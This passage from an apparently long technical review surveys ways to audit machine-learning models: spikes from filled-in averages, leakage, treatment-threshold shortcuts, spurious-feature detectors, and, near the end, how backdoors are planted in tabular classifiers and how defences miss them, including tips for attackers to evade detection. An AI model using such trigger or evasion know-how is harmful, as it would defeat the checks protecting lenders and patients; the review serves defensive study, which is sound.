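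Error bars could help sort real jumps from false ones, but the usual error bars on EBM curves, which come from refitting the model on random resamples of the data, are unreliable. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested such intervals on simulated data with 1,000 records and 5 to 20 inputs. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 29 to 51 percent of the time. The paper's own method reached about 95 percent, with intervals roughly five to seven times as wide. Its theory assumes that the true curves are Lipschitz (limited in steepness), so it doesn't cover real jumps. One of the simulated curves did contain a step, but the coverage figures are for the model as a whole, not for the step.

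### Better guesses can hide the error

Estimating the missing values more carefully removed the dip but made the problem worse. Chen and colleagues tried MissForest, which predicts a missing value from the patient's other measurements, and a method that averages the values of the most similar patients. The missing P/F ratios were probably close to 1,000, but both methods filled in much lower numbers. This mixed healthy patients with those who had poor lung function and lowered the predicted risk for ratios between 0 and 800. That range includes many more patients than the dip at 323.6, and a search for jumps could easily miss such a broad distortion.

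For urea, another blood measurement, the same methods produced many small spikes. A smoother model would remove them, but it would also remove the sharp dips that reveal where averages were filled in for missing values. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing separate curves for patients with measured values and patients with estimated ones. A large gap between the curves shows that the two groups differ in risk, even if the combined curve has no jump. Drawing separate curves requires a record of which values were missing.

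### An automatic detector for filled-in averages

Chen and colleagues also built a program that looks for such spikes. Filling gaps with the average leaves the average unchanged, so the program knows which bin to check. It has to decide whether the curve has an unusual spike there, and for this it calculates the second difference at each bin:

$$\frac{s_k-s_{k-1}}{d_k+d_{k-1}},\qquad\text{with}\quad s_k=\frac{f_{k+1}-f_k}{d_k},$$

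where $f_k$ is the score of bin $k$ and $d_k$ is the distance from the middle of that bin to the middle of the next, which is the average of their widths. The slope of the curve between those two points is $s_k$, so the top line is the slope after the bin minus the slope before it.

For the loan model, we can treat each income in the sweep as a bin of width 1 and its approval probability as the score. The second difference is then −0.526 at the spike at 4,400, 0.263 at the incomes on either side, and zero on the rest of the straight line. A steady slope therefore can't cause a false alarm here, though it can in a scan for a change in mean.

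The program pools the second differences from all the curves, leaving out the first and last bin of each. It passes them to Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly cuts a set of values at random points. Unusual values take fewer cuts to separate from the rest. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5 percent of bins count as outliers. If the bin containing the average is an outlier, the program reports a potentially harmful imputation.

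On MIMIC-II, the program reported 4 of the 13 continuous inputs. These included the P/F ratio and heart rate, whose spike was so small that the researchers had not noticed it by eye. The program did not report systolic blood pressure.

These results don't give an error rate. The program will flag about 5 percent of the bins in any model, even a clean one, because its users chose that percentage. If the flags fell at random, the expected number of inputs flagged at their average value would be 0.65 out of 13, and the chance of four or more would be about 0.3 percent. So the flags probably cluster at the averages, but there may be innocent reasons for that. The formula divides by bin width twice, so a small wiggle counts for more in a narrow bin, and bins are often narrowest where most of the records are. Units matter for the same reason. Measuring income in cents instead of euros would make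 its second differences 10,000 times smaller, unless the program first put all inputs on a common scale.

The program flagged none of the inputs that had no missing values. This is a small check against false alarms, since filled-in averages can't have caused a spike in those inputs' curves. Nine inputs in the dataset had missing values, so at least four of the 13 continuous ones had none. If there were only four, a program that wrongly flagged half of such inputs would still pass this check one time in sixteen. For the inputs that did have missing values, nobody independently established which imputations were harmful, so the heart-rate spike could be the program's most useful discovery or a false alarm.

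### Experiments with a planted error

Researchers who plant an error in the data know the right answer. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted one in US census data and used models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They replaced the age of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age, and the predictions spiked at 38. They gave eleven data scientists the data, a model and a tool that drew the model's curves or similar plots, and asked them how age related to income.

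Only four of the eleven participants noticed a problem, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. One participant who saw the spike wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, planted the same error in some of their many samples from the census data. They trained a classifier to recognise models trained on the affected samples from the contribution each input made to the predictions for a set of people. With additive models, the classifier was right 87.7 percent of the time when it saw the contributions for ten people, and always right when it saw them for a hundred. Twenty paid online workers, who saw plots for a thousand people at a time, were right 64.4 percent of the time.

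The workers evidently overlooked information that was in the plots. But the classifier's perfect score is weak evidence of how well detectors work in general, because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact error in this dataset, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would not have.

Language models can help read the graphs. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, which is now several generations old, correctly identified the biggest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. Someone still has to find out what caused the jump, which may be harmless.

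### Testing whether values are missing at random

Chen and colleagues measured error rates for a different test, which checks whether values are missing completely at random, meaning that every record is equally likely to have a missing value. This could happen if a clerk spilled coffee on a few forms. Filling in the average is most dangerous when that isn't true and the people with missing values differ from the rest.

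The test requires missing values to have their own code, such as −5 for a measurement that can't be negative. The EBM then learns a score $\hat\theta$ for that code. If the gaps are random, these patients should have average risk, so the true score should be zero. The test divides the learned score by its standard error,

$$\sqrt W=\frac{\hat\theta}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta)},$$

and rejects randomness if a value so far from zero would occur less than 5 percent of the time by chance.

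To evaluate their test, the researchers deleted ages from the MIMIC-II records, either at random or according to the patients' other measurements. They compared it with Little's test, a standard method from 1988, on 200 datasets of each kind. The table gives the share of datasets in which each test rejected the hypothesis that ages were deleted at random.

| Ages deleted | Random gaps: Little's test | Random gaps: EBM test | Non-random gaps: Little's test | Non-random gaps: EBM test |
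|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 89.0% |

Every rejection in the columns for random gaps is a false alarm. Chen and colleagues conclude that their EBM test recognises random gaps more reliably when 20 or 30 percent of values are missing, and the table supports this. But Little's test had false alarm rates close to the intended 5 percent and detected every non-random case, while the EBM test missed about one in ten. A fairer comparison would first adjust both tests to the same false alarm rate. The EBM test can also detect only gaps that are related to the outcome, because it compares risk.

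These error rates don't apply to the spike detector. The test checks one score at a known place, where only patients with missing values can be, whereas the detector has to distinguish a spike from the ordinary roughness of a curve.

A rejection doesn't explain why the values are missing. To find out, Chen and colleagues trained EBMs to predict which patients lacked a given measurement. For sodium, the AUC was 98 percent. The most important predictor was bilirubin, which doctors measure to check the liver. When a patient had a bilirubin result, the curve was flat at −0.4, so sodium was less likely to be missing whatever the result. When bilirubin was missing, the average score was 0.93. This is because laboratories measure bilirubin as part of a larger panel of blood tests that always includes sodium. An inspector who finds a suspicious spike could use such a model to learn how the gaps arose.

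### Additive models with terms for missing values

It is also possible to build the model so that missing values never share a place on the curve with real ones. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, present a method called M-GAM that adds a separate score for each reason why an entry may be missing:

$$h_j(x_j)=f_j(x_j)+\sum_{m}\beta_{j,m}\,\mathbf 1\{x_j\text{ is missing for reason }m\}.$$

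One of their datasets, on consumer credit, codes three such reasons as −7, −8 and −9. M-GAM also has terms that adjust the curves of other inputs when an entry is missing. In the loan model, for example, the curve for rent could change if the income line were blank. If nobody had filled in the blanks beforehand, they could not cause a spike at an income of 4,400 in an M-GAM, so the inspector would have fewer explanations to check.

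With these extra terms, a form with twenty entries and one reason for gaps would need 420 curves, scores and adjustments instead of 20 curves. M-GAM therefore penalizes every non-zero coefficient during training. With 20 non-zero coefficients, it beat several much more complicated models on the credit data. On four real datasets, no other method was substantially more accurate than M-GAM. When the researchers deleted more entries in a way that depended on the outcome, M-GAM did much better than methods that filled the gaps.

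McTavish and colleagues also proved that filling in every missing entry with its true value can lower the best achievable accuracy, because it erases the record of which entries were missing. In their example, the complete inputs predict the outcome correctly with probability $1-k_1$, and whether an entry is missing matches the outcome with probability $1-k_2$, where $k_2$ is smaller than $k_1$. If $k_1$ is 0.3 and $k_2$ is 0.1, a model with all the true values is right 70 percent of the time, while a model that uses only whether the entry is missing is right 90 percent of the time.

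But such clues can stop working. McTavish and colleagues warn that patterns of missing values are especially likely to change after a model goes into use, particularly in medicine. If the lender started asking long-standing customers for their income, a blank would no longer identify them. An attacker could also use a pattern of blanks as a trigger. M-GAM makes the scores for blanks visible, but the lender has to keep checking that those scores still make sense.

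### A leak that causes no jump

Some data problems affect a model much more than a narrow spike does, without causing a jump in its outputs. One is target leakage, in which an input is a consequence of the outcome the model is meant to predict. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues studied it in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. The models had to identify people who had had a heart attack. Earlier studies of this survey had typically reported an AUC of about 0.89.

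Two of the 39 inputs were suspect: whether a doctor had ever diagnosed angina or coronary heart disease, and whether the person had had a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order a scan because of a heart attack. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten kinds of model with and without these two inputs. Every model had an AUC between 0.890 and 0.894 with them and lost about 0.05 without them. The EBM, for example, fell from 0.893 to 0.843.

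A search for jumps would almost certainly not have found this leak, because both inputs are yes-or-no answers with nothing in between. Chen and colleagues' detector leaves out the first and last bin of each curve, so it would skip these two-bin curves entirely. A person reading the EBM's curves might notice that angina has a large effect, but this would look medically sensible, and it correctly describes the survey data. The model fails only at its intended job of finding people with undiagnosed heart disease. For someone with known angina, Bin Tareaf and colleagues write, the model merely repeats what is already on record.

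They found the leak by considering when each piece of information arises. Before training any model, they sorted the inputs by how likely each was to be a consequence of the outcome, and then measured how much accuracy fell as they removed the riskiest ones. An inspector could do the same for the loan model by asking which entries staff add to the form only after making a decision.

Removing the two inputs may not remove the whole leak. Bin Tareaf and colleagues note that the time since a person's last check-up may still reflect care that followed a heart attack. In a separate experiment on fairness, they deleted every term involving sex from a trained EBM. This narrowed the gap between its detection rates for men and women from 12.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Some gap remained because other inputs still carried some of the same information.

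## Does the search expose shortcuts and spurious features?

The search can expose a shortcut that begins at a particular value. The clearest examples come from hospitals, where doctors often start a treatment once a measurement passes a round number. A model trained on the results can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the illness. But many shortcuts don't produce a jump in the model's output, so finding them takes other methods.

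### How a treatment threshold causes a jump

Suppose a disease raises a blood measurement, and the risk of death without treatment rises 5 percentage points with each unit, from 10 percent at a level of 2 to 30 percent at a level of 6. A treatment holds the risk at 15 percent at every level, so it helps everyone above 3. If doctors treat only patients at 4 or higher, the recorded risk climbs to 20 percent just below 4, drops abruptly to 15 percent at 4, and stays there. Patients between 3 and 4 go untreated, although treatment would lower their risk.

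If doctors started treatment at exactly 3, the curve would bend there but not jump, because the risk at that level is 15 percent with or without treatment. A search for jumps therefore finds only badly placed thresholds. Doctors may also follow a threshold loosely. If the share of treated patients grows steadily from zero at 3.5 to 100 percent at 4.5, the recorded risk peaks at about 17.8 percent and then declines, so the curve reverses direction instead of jumping. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases of this kind, combining four assumptions about the benefit of treatment with either strict or loose adherence. All the distortions they saw were breaks or reversals.

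In the strict version of the example, a model trained on the records predicts a 15 percent risk for a patient at level 6 and a 19.5 percent risk for a patient at level 3.9. Both predictions are accurate as long as doctors keep treating the sicker patient. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat, it would give the sicker patient lower priority. The model has learned a shortcut, because very high levels go with a lower risk only while doctors treat the patients who have them.

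### Two tests for the shape of a risk curve

Lengerich and colleagues looked for these shapes in four sets of records. One covers pneumonia patients at 78 hospitals in 23 US states in 1987 and 1988, with 46 inputs per patient. The others are three successive versions of MIMIC, the intensive-care records of a single hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. They trained explainable boosting machines to predict death and computed error bars from 100 random resamples of the data.

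To test for a break, the program goes through the thresholds $t_1, t_2, \dots$ in a curve one at a time. Let $y_j$ be the height of the curve $f$ at $t_j$. The program replaces the part of the curve around $t_j$ with a straight line,

$$\tilde f(x)=y_{j-1}+\frac{x-t_{j-1}}{t_{j+1}-t_{j-1}}\,(y_{j+1}-y_{j-1})\quad\text{for } t_{j-1}\le x<t_{j+1},$$

and leaves the rest as it was. It then compares how probable the recorded outcomes $Y$ are under the two curves, given the patients' data $X$:

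$$T_d=\log P(Y\mid X,f)-\log P(Y\mid X,\tilde f).$$

For an outcome such as death, each logarithm is a sum over patients of $\log p$ for those who died and $\log(1-p)$ for those who survived, where $p$ is the predicted risk. The two curves agree outside the straightened part, so the terms for patients there cancel out and only the terms for patients near the suspected break remain.

Suppose 100 patients sit just below a break and 100 just above it. The stepped curve gives the two groups risks of 30 and 10 percent, and 30 patients in the first group and 10 in the second die. If the groups lie a quarter and three quarters of the way along the line, the straightened curve gives them risks of about 23 and 13 percent. Then $T_d$ is 1.7, so the outcomes are about 5.5 times as probable under the stepped curve as under the straightened one. At the same death rates, the ratio is 1.2 with ten patients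 on each side and more than 20 million with 1,000.

The comparison can favour the step because the model fitted its steps to these same outcomes, while nobody refits the straight line to them. The error bars offer little protection against this, since Fang and colleagues found them far too narrow.

To test for a reversal, the program calculates the slope at each threshold,

$$s_j=\frac{y_{j+1}-y_{j-1}}{t_{j+1}-t_{j-1}},$$

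drops the zeros, and runs a change-point method on the signs of the remaining slopes. A steady climb gives nothing but plus signs, so it can't cause the false alarm that it causes in a scan for a change in mean. The program reports only peaks, where plus changes to minus, because a valley usually just marks the healthy range. In the pneumonia data, the curve for creatinine, the sign of failing kidneys, has a valley at about 1 milligram per decilitre, which is normal, and a peak at about 3.5, which is suspicious.

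### Breaks at round numbers

These are the main irregularities that Lengerich and colleagues describe:

| Input | What the risk of death does | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | rises abruptly below 80 mmHg | pneumonia |
| Blood urea nitrogen | rises steeply from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80 | pneumonia |
| Age | jumps at 50, 55 and 60 in older records, and at 80 in all three versions | intensive care |
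| Sodium | rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 | intensive care, all three versions |
| Creatinine | is highest from 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | intensive care, newest version |

The sodium curve is particularly odd because patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, even though the healthy range is 135 to 145. The newest records also list treatments, and they show that staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium around 150 and above. The same kind of check linked the fall in risk at high creatinine to dialysis. The recorded risk peaks at a creatinine of 3.5, which is a threshold in two widely used scores of how ill a patient is, APACHE II and SOFA. Under APACHE II, however, more creatinine always means more risk.

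The jumps at 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the three decades, which Lengerich and colleagues take as a sign that care improved. Sample size may also have contributed, since the newest version has about three times as many hospital stays as the oldest, and a curve based on more patients has less noise.

### Do the jumps really come from treatment?

Nobody knows which of these breaks come from treatment thresholds, because the study has no ground truth to check against. The explanation is best supported for sodium and creatinine, where Lengerich and colleagues matched the curve against treatment records. They reported no such match for blood pressure or age. Those breaks could also come from sparse data, or from the tree-based model itself, as in the experiment by Chang and colleagues.

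A break at a round age is weaker evidence than it seems. One in five whole-year ages is a multiple of five, and three in five are within a year of one. So even if breaks fell at random, an inspector who accepted ages one year off would count most of them as evidence that doctors use round ages.

Medical researchers have often reported thresholds that do not exist. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* (Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues, 2014) collected 33 studies of heart failure with 8,946 patients. Each study had tested whether patients below some level of peak oxygen uptake, a measure of fitness, were more likely to die. In the 18 studies that found a significant difference, the thresholds ranged from 10 to 18 millilitres per kilogram per minute and correlated strongly (0.86) with the average uptake of each study's patients. The 15 studies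 that found no significant difference had tested thresholds about three times as far from their patients' average uptake.

Giannoni and colleagues then simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly from 0.01 to 15 percent. They split the patients at many levels and kept the split that gave the most significant difference in survival. Every simulation produced an apparently optimal threshold near the middle of the sample. A cumulative-sum scan makes the same error on a steady slope. When they added a real step that was distinctly larger than the background slope, the method found it reliably.

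The test for breaks avoids this error because it looks only at a small neighbourhood and compares the step with a slope. But the simulation suggests why doctors might use badly placed thresholds. In 2014, an uptake of 14 was still a common criterion for a heart transplant. A good treatment threshold lies where the risks with and without treatment cross, like the level of 3 in the invented example. A study of only untreated patients can't show where that is.

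*Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence that doctors change their decisions at a round age. The patients studied were on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and entered hospital with a heart attack close to their 80th birthday. Of the 4,426 who arrived in the two weeks before the birthday, 7.0 percent had bypass surgery, compared with 5.3 percent of the 5,036 who arrived in the two weeks after it. No guideline recommends fewer operations from that age, and the study found no such gap at the three birthdays before or the three after.

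After adjustment for differences between the patients, 17.7 percent of the younger group and 19.8 percent of the older group died within 30 days. That fits the jump at 80 in the intensive-care records. Surgery fell by 1.7 percentage points and deaths rose by 2.1, so the missing operations can't account for all the extra deaths, even if every one would have saved a life. Other care may have changed at 80 as well, or chance may have enlarged the gap in deaths, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.7 points. Olenski and colleagues also say they can't completely rule out other differences between the groups.

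### Shortcuts without a jump

The pneumonia records also contain shortcuts that a search for jumps would miss. A history of chest pain lowered the predicted odds of death by more than 30 percent, asthma by 20 percent and chronic lung disease by 18 percent, probably because doctors treat such patients more aggressively. These are yes-or-no inputs, so they leave no jump to find. The search would also miss a model's smooth reliance on a feature, such as the loan model's preference for long comments. Photographs, sound recordings and free text don't come with a list of inputs to sweep.

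Researchers have mostly tried two other approaches. One is to identify which parts of an input influenced the model and have a person judge whether they should have. The other is to add or remove a feature and see whether the output changes.

### Early tests of explanations

By the early 2020s, many people hoped that explanation methods would reveal shortcuts. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by planting shortcuts in image classifiers. The classifiers estimated bone maturity from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. In the bone task, for example, every X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital's tag.

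They checked whether a model relied on the signal by adding it to pictures of other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85 percent of these pictures switched to the linked class, and normal if fewer than 10 percent did for every signal and class. The test is simple and direct, but it requires knowing which signal to add.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would help someone who didn't know about the shortcut. One common explanation is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most for a prediction. They compared the heatmaps for pictures with a tag against an ideal map that marks only the tag. A similarity near 0 means the maps have almost nothing in common, and 1 means they are identical.

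| Heatmap method | Bone X-rays: spurious model | Bone X-rays: normal model | Dogs: spurious model | Dogs: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The spurious models' heatmaps highlight the tag, but so do the heatmaps of models that ignore it. With the gradient method on dogs, the normal model's heatmaps are even closer to the ideal than the spurious model's. An inspector who relied on these heatmaps would wrongly flag many models. All the heatmap methods worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

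In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who were not warned about spurious signals gave the spurious models a median of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. So the explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who were warned, only the group that used TCAV gave a median as low as 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

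In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) gave people the narrower task of judging whether a feature inside an image classifier showed the object itself or something else. They took 232 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and selected the five features that contributed most to each class. Five online workers judged each of these 1,160 features using the five pictures that activated it most, with heatmaps. By majority vote, 160 features were spurious, and they affected 93 classes.

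Singla and Feizi then checked whether an ordinary classifier used these features. They collected 65 pictures for each feature, 52,521 different pictures in all, and added a little noise to the highlighted region. For the class "drake", a male duck, the classifier was 95.4 percent accurate on clean pictures. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, but noise on the duck lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

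This worked better than showing people heatmaps and asking them to judge the whole model, because the workers judged one feature at a time and a separate experiment measured how much the model relied on each feature. But this method can find only features that a person can see and point to. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that neural networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts can't see any sign of it.

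### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls spurious correlations a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. It reports that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler features, have shown promise with simple spurious features but often fail on data unlike the training data. Several newer detectors do well in tests on planted shortcuts, though most of these tests are small.

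The detector closest to a search for jumps is for series of measurements over time. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, altered a single point, the first one, in every training series of one class. On one dataset, a similar change lowered a model's test accuracy from 90 to 49 percent. Their detector calculates how steeply the model's error changes with the value at each time $t$. It averages these slopes over all training series of a class, takes the absolute value $\delta_t$, and computes

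$$\text{score}=\frac{\max_t \delta_t}{\sum_t \delta_t}.$$

The score is high if the model is much more sensitive to one moment than to the rest. With a threshold of 0.15, the detector found the planted shortcut in 19 of 24 datasets. It flagged none of the 24 models trained on unaltered data, but in 4 of the 24 altered datasets it also flagged the class without the shortcut.

The absence of alarms on clean models is only partly reassuring, because the highest clean score was 0.146, just under the threshold. It came from the shortest series, which had 24 points. If a model is equally sensitive to all points, each has a share of 0.042 in a series of 24 and 0.001 in a series of 900, so a fixed threshold makes false alarms more likely for short series. Ibarra and colleagues also left out 16 of the 40 datasets they tried, because the planted point had no clear effect in them. The method requires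 access to the model's internals and training data, while a sweep needs neither.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a detector that names an audio classifier's shortcut in words. The detector silences short pieces of a recording to find which ones matter, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models then describe these fragments, and another language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five recurring concepts. The detector reports a concept if the descriptions from at least three of the six models lead to it.

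The researchers trained five classifiers on data where one class always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter, and five on data without that sound. Four of the first five learned the shortcut. Average recall, the share of recordings sorted correctly, fell most for the liquids classifier, from 0.85 to 0.58 on recordings without the women's speech that had accompanied liquids in training. The detector identified three of the four shortcuts clearly, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the fourth, wind with birds, it reported only "continuous sound".

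None of the planted sounds appeared in the reports on the clean classifiers. But for the clean applause classifier, the detector reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as "applause". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to models that misclassified dense clapping, and "beep" to music that the silencing had cut off. Most of the recordings did contain crowd noise. A user who didn't know which sounds had been planted would have to check each of these before trusting the detector's report.

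For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) finds features that predict the label in the data, then tests whether the classifier uses them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes yes-or-no features, written as short programs, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The system keeps the features that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the feature while preserving the meaning, and the system measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

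They tried this on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of ten features that predicted the answer, BERT, an older language model, relied on nine, and its relative RoBERTa on six. One feature, "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of one label tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it. So a strong pattern in the training data is a reason to test a model, but it doesn't prove that the model learned the pattern. *SpurLens* (2025), a detector for models that handle images and text, looks for cues such as a teething toy in pictures of baby pacifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that it compares pictures that happen to contain the cue with pictures that don't, so it measures a correlation and not the cue's effect.

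The controls were classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, a task where many words legitimately predict the answer. The system tested 13 such features and flagged none, although this was a single training run of one kind of model. The rewriting is fairly reliable, as 94 of 100 accepted edits that were checked kept the correct label. An edit can still change more than the intended feature, and the method can't find shortcuts that no short program can express, such as topic or style.

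*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests seven large language models from 2025 without access to their internals. Its system covered 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the system writes two versions of every application it tests, one that promotes the feature and one that removes it, and asks the model under test to decide on both.

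The analysis uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. A gap of that size could arise if 224 of 2,500 applications succeeded only with the sentence and 131 only without it. Because changes in wording or layout can flip a language model's answer too, some pairs will differ whatever the feature. If the feature has no influence, though, about as many should flip one way as the other. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

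$$\frac{(224-131)^2}{224+131}\approx 24.4,$$

a value that chance would produce less than once in a million times. The system divides the usual 5 percent significance level by the number of features it tests, so that testing many features doesn't produce many false alarms.

The system found that two or three of the seven models favoured loan applicants who wrote in a formal tone or seemed proficient in English, by 2 to 5 points. To test how many biases the system misses, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed one model to favour or disfavour certain features. The system detected 34 of the 40 secret biases. It also discarded all 40 biases that the model stated openly, because it is meant to find only influences that models leave out of their written reasoning. The published accuracy of 92.5 percent combines these two results, so it doesn't measure how often the system would flag a model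 with no bias. Someone looking for shortcuts in general would want to keep the openly stated biases too.

The system can test only the features that the language model suggests. It also compares just two versions of each application, so it can show that a feature matters but not whether its effect is gradual or starts at a threshold. Someone inspecting the loan model could combine the two methods by having a language model propose features, testing each one with paired applications, and then sweeping those with intermediate values, such as comment length.

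## How well are backdoors in classifiers detected?

Researchers who test backdoor detectors plant the backdoors themselves, so they know which models have one and can count both misses and false alarms. They have done this with thousands of classifiers, many of them for images. Early scanners caught small, fixed triggers in their first tests but did little better than guessing on larger or more varied triggers. False alarms have been a problem throughout.

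### Triggers in tables

The attack by Pleiter and colleagues is the closest to the loan example. They planted backdoors in models trained on tables of 100,000 to 11 million records about forest types, particle collisions, loans and objects in the night sky. Most of the models were transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, adapted to tables. The attack also worked on XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the outputs of decision trees.

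Their single-entry triggers, which used values just outside the range of the data, worked almost perfectly in most cases. The triggers that combined the most common values of three entries also had success rates close to 100 percent in most cases, and the weakest transformer averaged 90 percent. For the particle data, the success rate overstates the backdoor's effect, because a clean model already predicted the attacker's class most of the time when given the same three values.

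A sweep that goes far enough beyond the largest value on record would find the out-of-range triggers. It would find a three-value trigger only in a background that already contains two of the three values. If each value occurs in 20 percent of records, independently of the others, then 4 percent of records contain any given two. In that case, 74 random backgrounds have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such record. An attacker can raise the number of backgrounds needed by choosing values that rarely occur together.

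Pleiter and colleagues tested a defence that is very close to a sweep. They tried many candidate values for one entry and recorded the share of test records the model assigned to each class. A value is suspect if it makes the model assign nearly all records to one class. The defence worked, with no false alarms, when the trigger was in an unimportant entry, the slope of the terrain.

Detection worked badly when the trigger was in the elevation, which matters a great deal for predicting forest type. Even a clean model assigned records with high elevations to a single class. The backdoored model also assigned every record to an unrelated class at elevations near 500, which would have misled an inspector about which class the attacker was targeting. The loan data had a similar problem when the trigger used two entries, because changing only one of them did not always activate the backdoor. In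 a clean model, setting the loan's credit grade to one particular value put more than 90 percent of records in one class, so an inspector would probably have mistaken that harmless value for the trigger.

The researchers concluded that this kind of defence doesn't transfer easily to tables. However, they judged each value by how completely it sent records to one class, not by how abruptly the share of records in that class changed. If a clean model's preference builds up gradually with elevation while the trigger's effect appears suddenly, a test for jumps could tell them apart, but the researchers did not run one.

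Their most successful defence, Spectral Signatures, examines the training records. The program feeds each record to the trained model and notes the activity of 64 neurons near the output, written as a vector $h_i$. It then finds the direction $v$ that accounts for most of the activity across all the records and gives each record the score

$$s_i = h_i \cdot v.$$

Poisoned records should have different scores from clean ones. They did in most of the tests, including many with three-value triggers, but not with the three-value trigger in the particle data. An attacker who knew about the defence could defeat it in most cases by using values typical of the target class. On the forest data, the poisoned records remained distinguishable, but the scores for a harmless class showed a similar pattern and could have caused a false alarm. The defence also requires the training data, and a dishonest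 company that trains the lender's model would not hand over the poisoned records.

The remaining defence, Fine-Pruning, tries to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. It switches off the neurons that are least active on clean records and then retrains the model briefly. On one forest model, it gave these results:

| Stage | Accuracy on clean records | Success rate of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
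| Before | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After switching off neurons | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After retraining | 92.1% | 4.2% |

The researchers had to switch off half of the output neurons in the layers they pruned, and the trigger's success rate began to fall only after about 20 percent were off. They could measure this because they knew the trigger, but a real defender doesn't know it and has to guess when to stop. If the model had no backdoor, pruning lowers its accuracy without any benefit.

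### Blank entries as a trigger

A trigger can consist solely of which values are missing from a record. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on models that used intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The input was a table of 17 measurements for each of 48 hours, or 816 cells. Each cell held a value and a marker showing whether staff had measured it or a program had filled it in. The trigger was a particular pattern of these markers.

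All four kinds of model tested did worse than random guessing on records with the trigger, but their accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed. A sweep of blood pressure or any other measurement would show nothing unusual, because it doesn't change which values are blank.

The inspector could instead switch the markers one at a time, which takes only 816 queries for one patient. Whether this helps depends on the model. One of the four models was linear, meaning that it adds up the markers' separate effects, so its response cannot depend on one exact combination. The inspector can read each marker's effect from the model's coefficients, but the total effect may be spread over so many markers that none of them causes a noticeable jump. The other three models were neural networks, whose response can depend on an exact combination, so switching one marker at a time could miss it.

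To make the trigger inconspicuous, Joe and colleagues generated it with a program that had learned what real patterns of blanks look like. When they compared the program's patterns with real ones, the two were more alike than the typical pair of real patterns 45 percent of the time. With no difference between generated and real patterns, the figure would have been 50 percent. This suggests that someone glancing through the records would not notice the trigger, but the researchers tested neither human inspectors nor backdoor scanners.

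The attack is hard to carry out on a model whose input doesn't show which values are missing. This leaves the data's owner with a trade-off, because the separate code for missing values that Chen and colleagues recommend also lets a model learn a pattern of blanks.

### An unusually short path to one class

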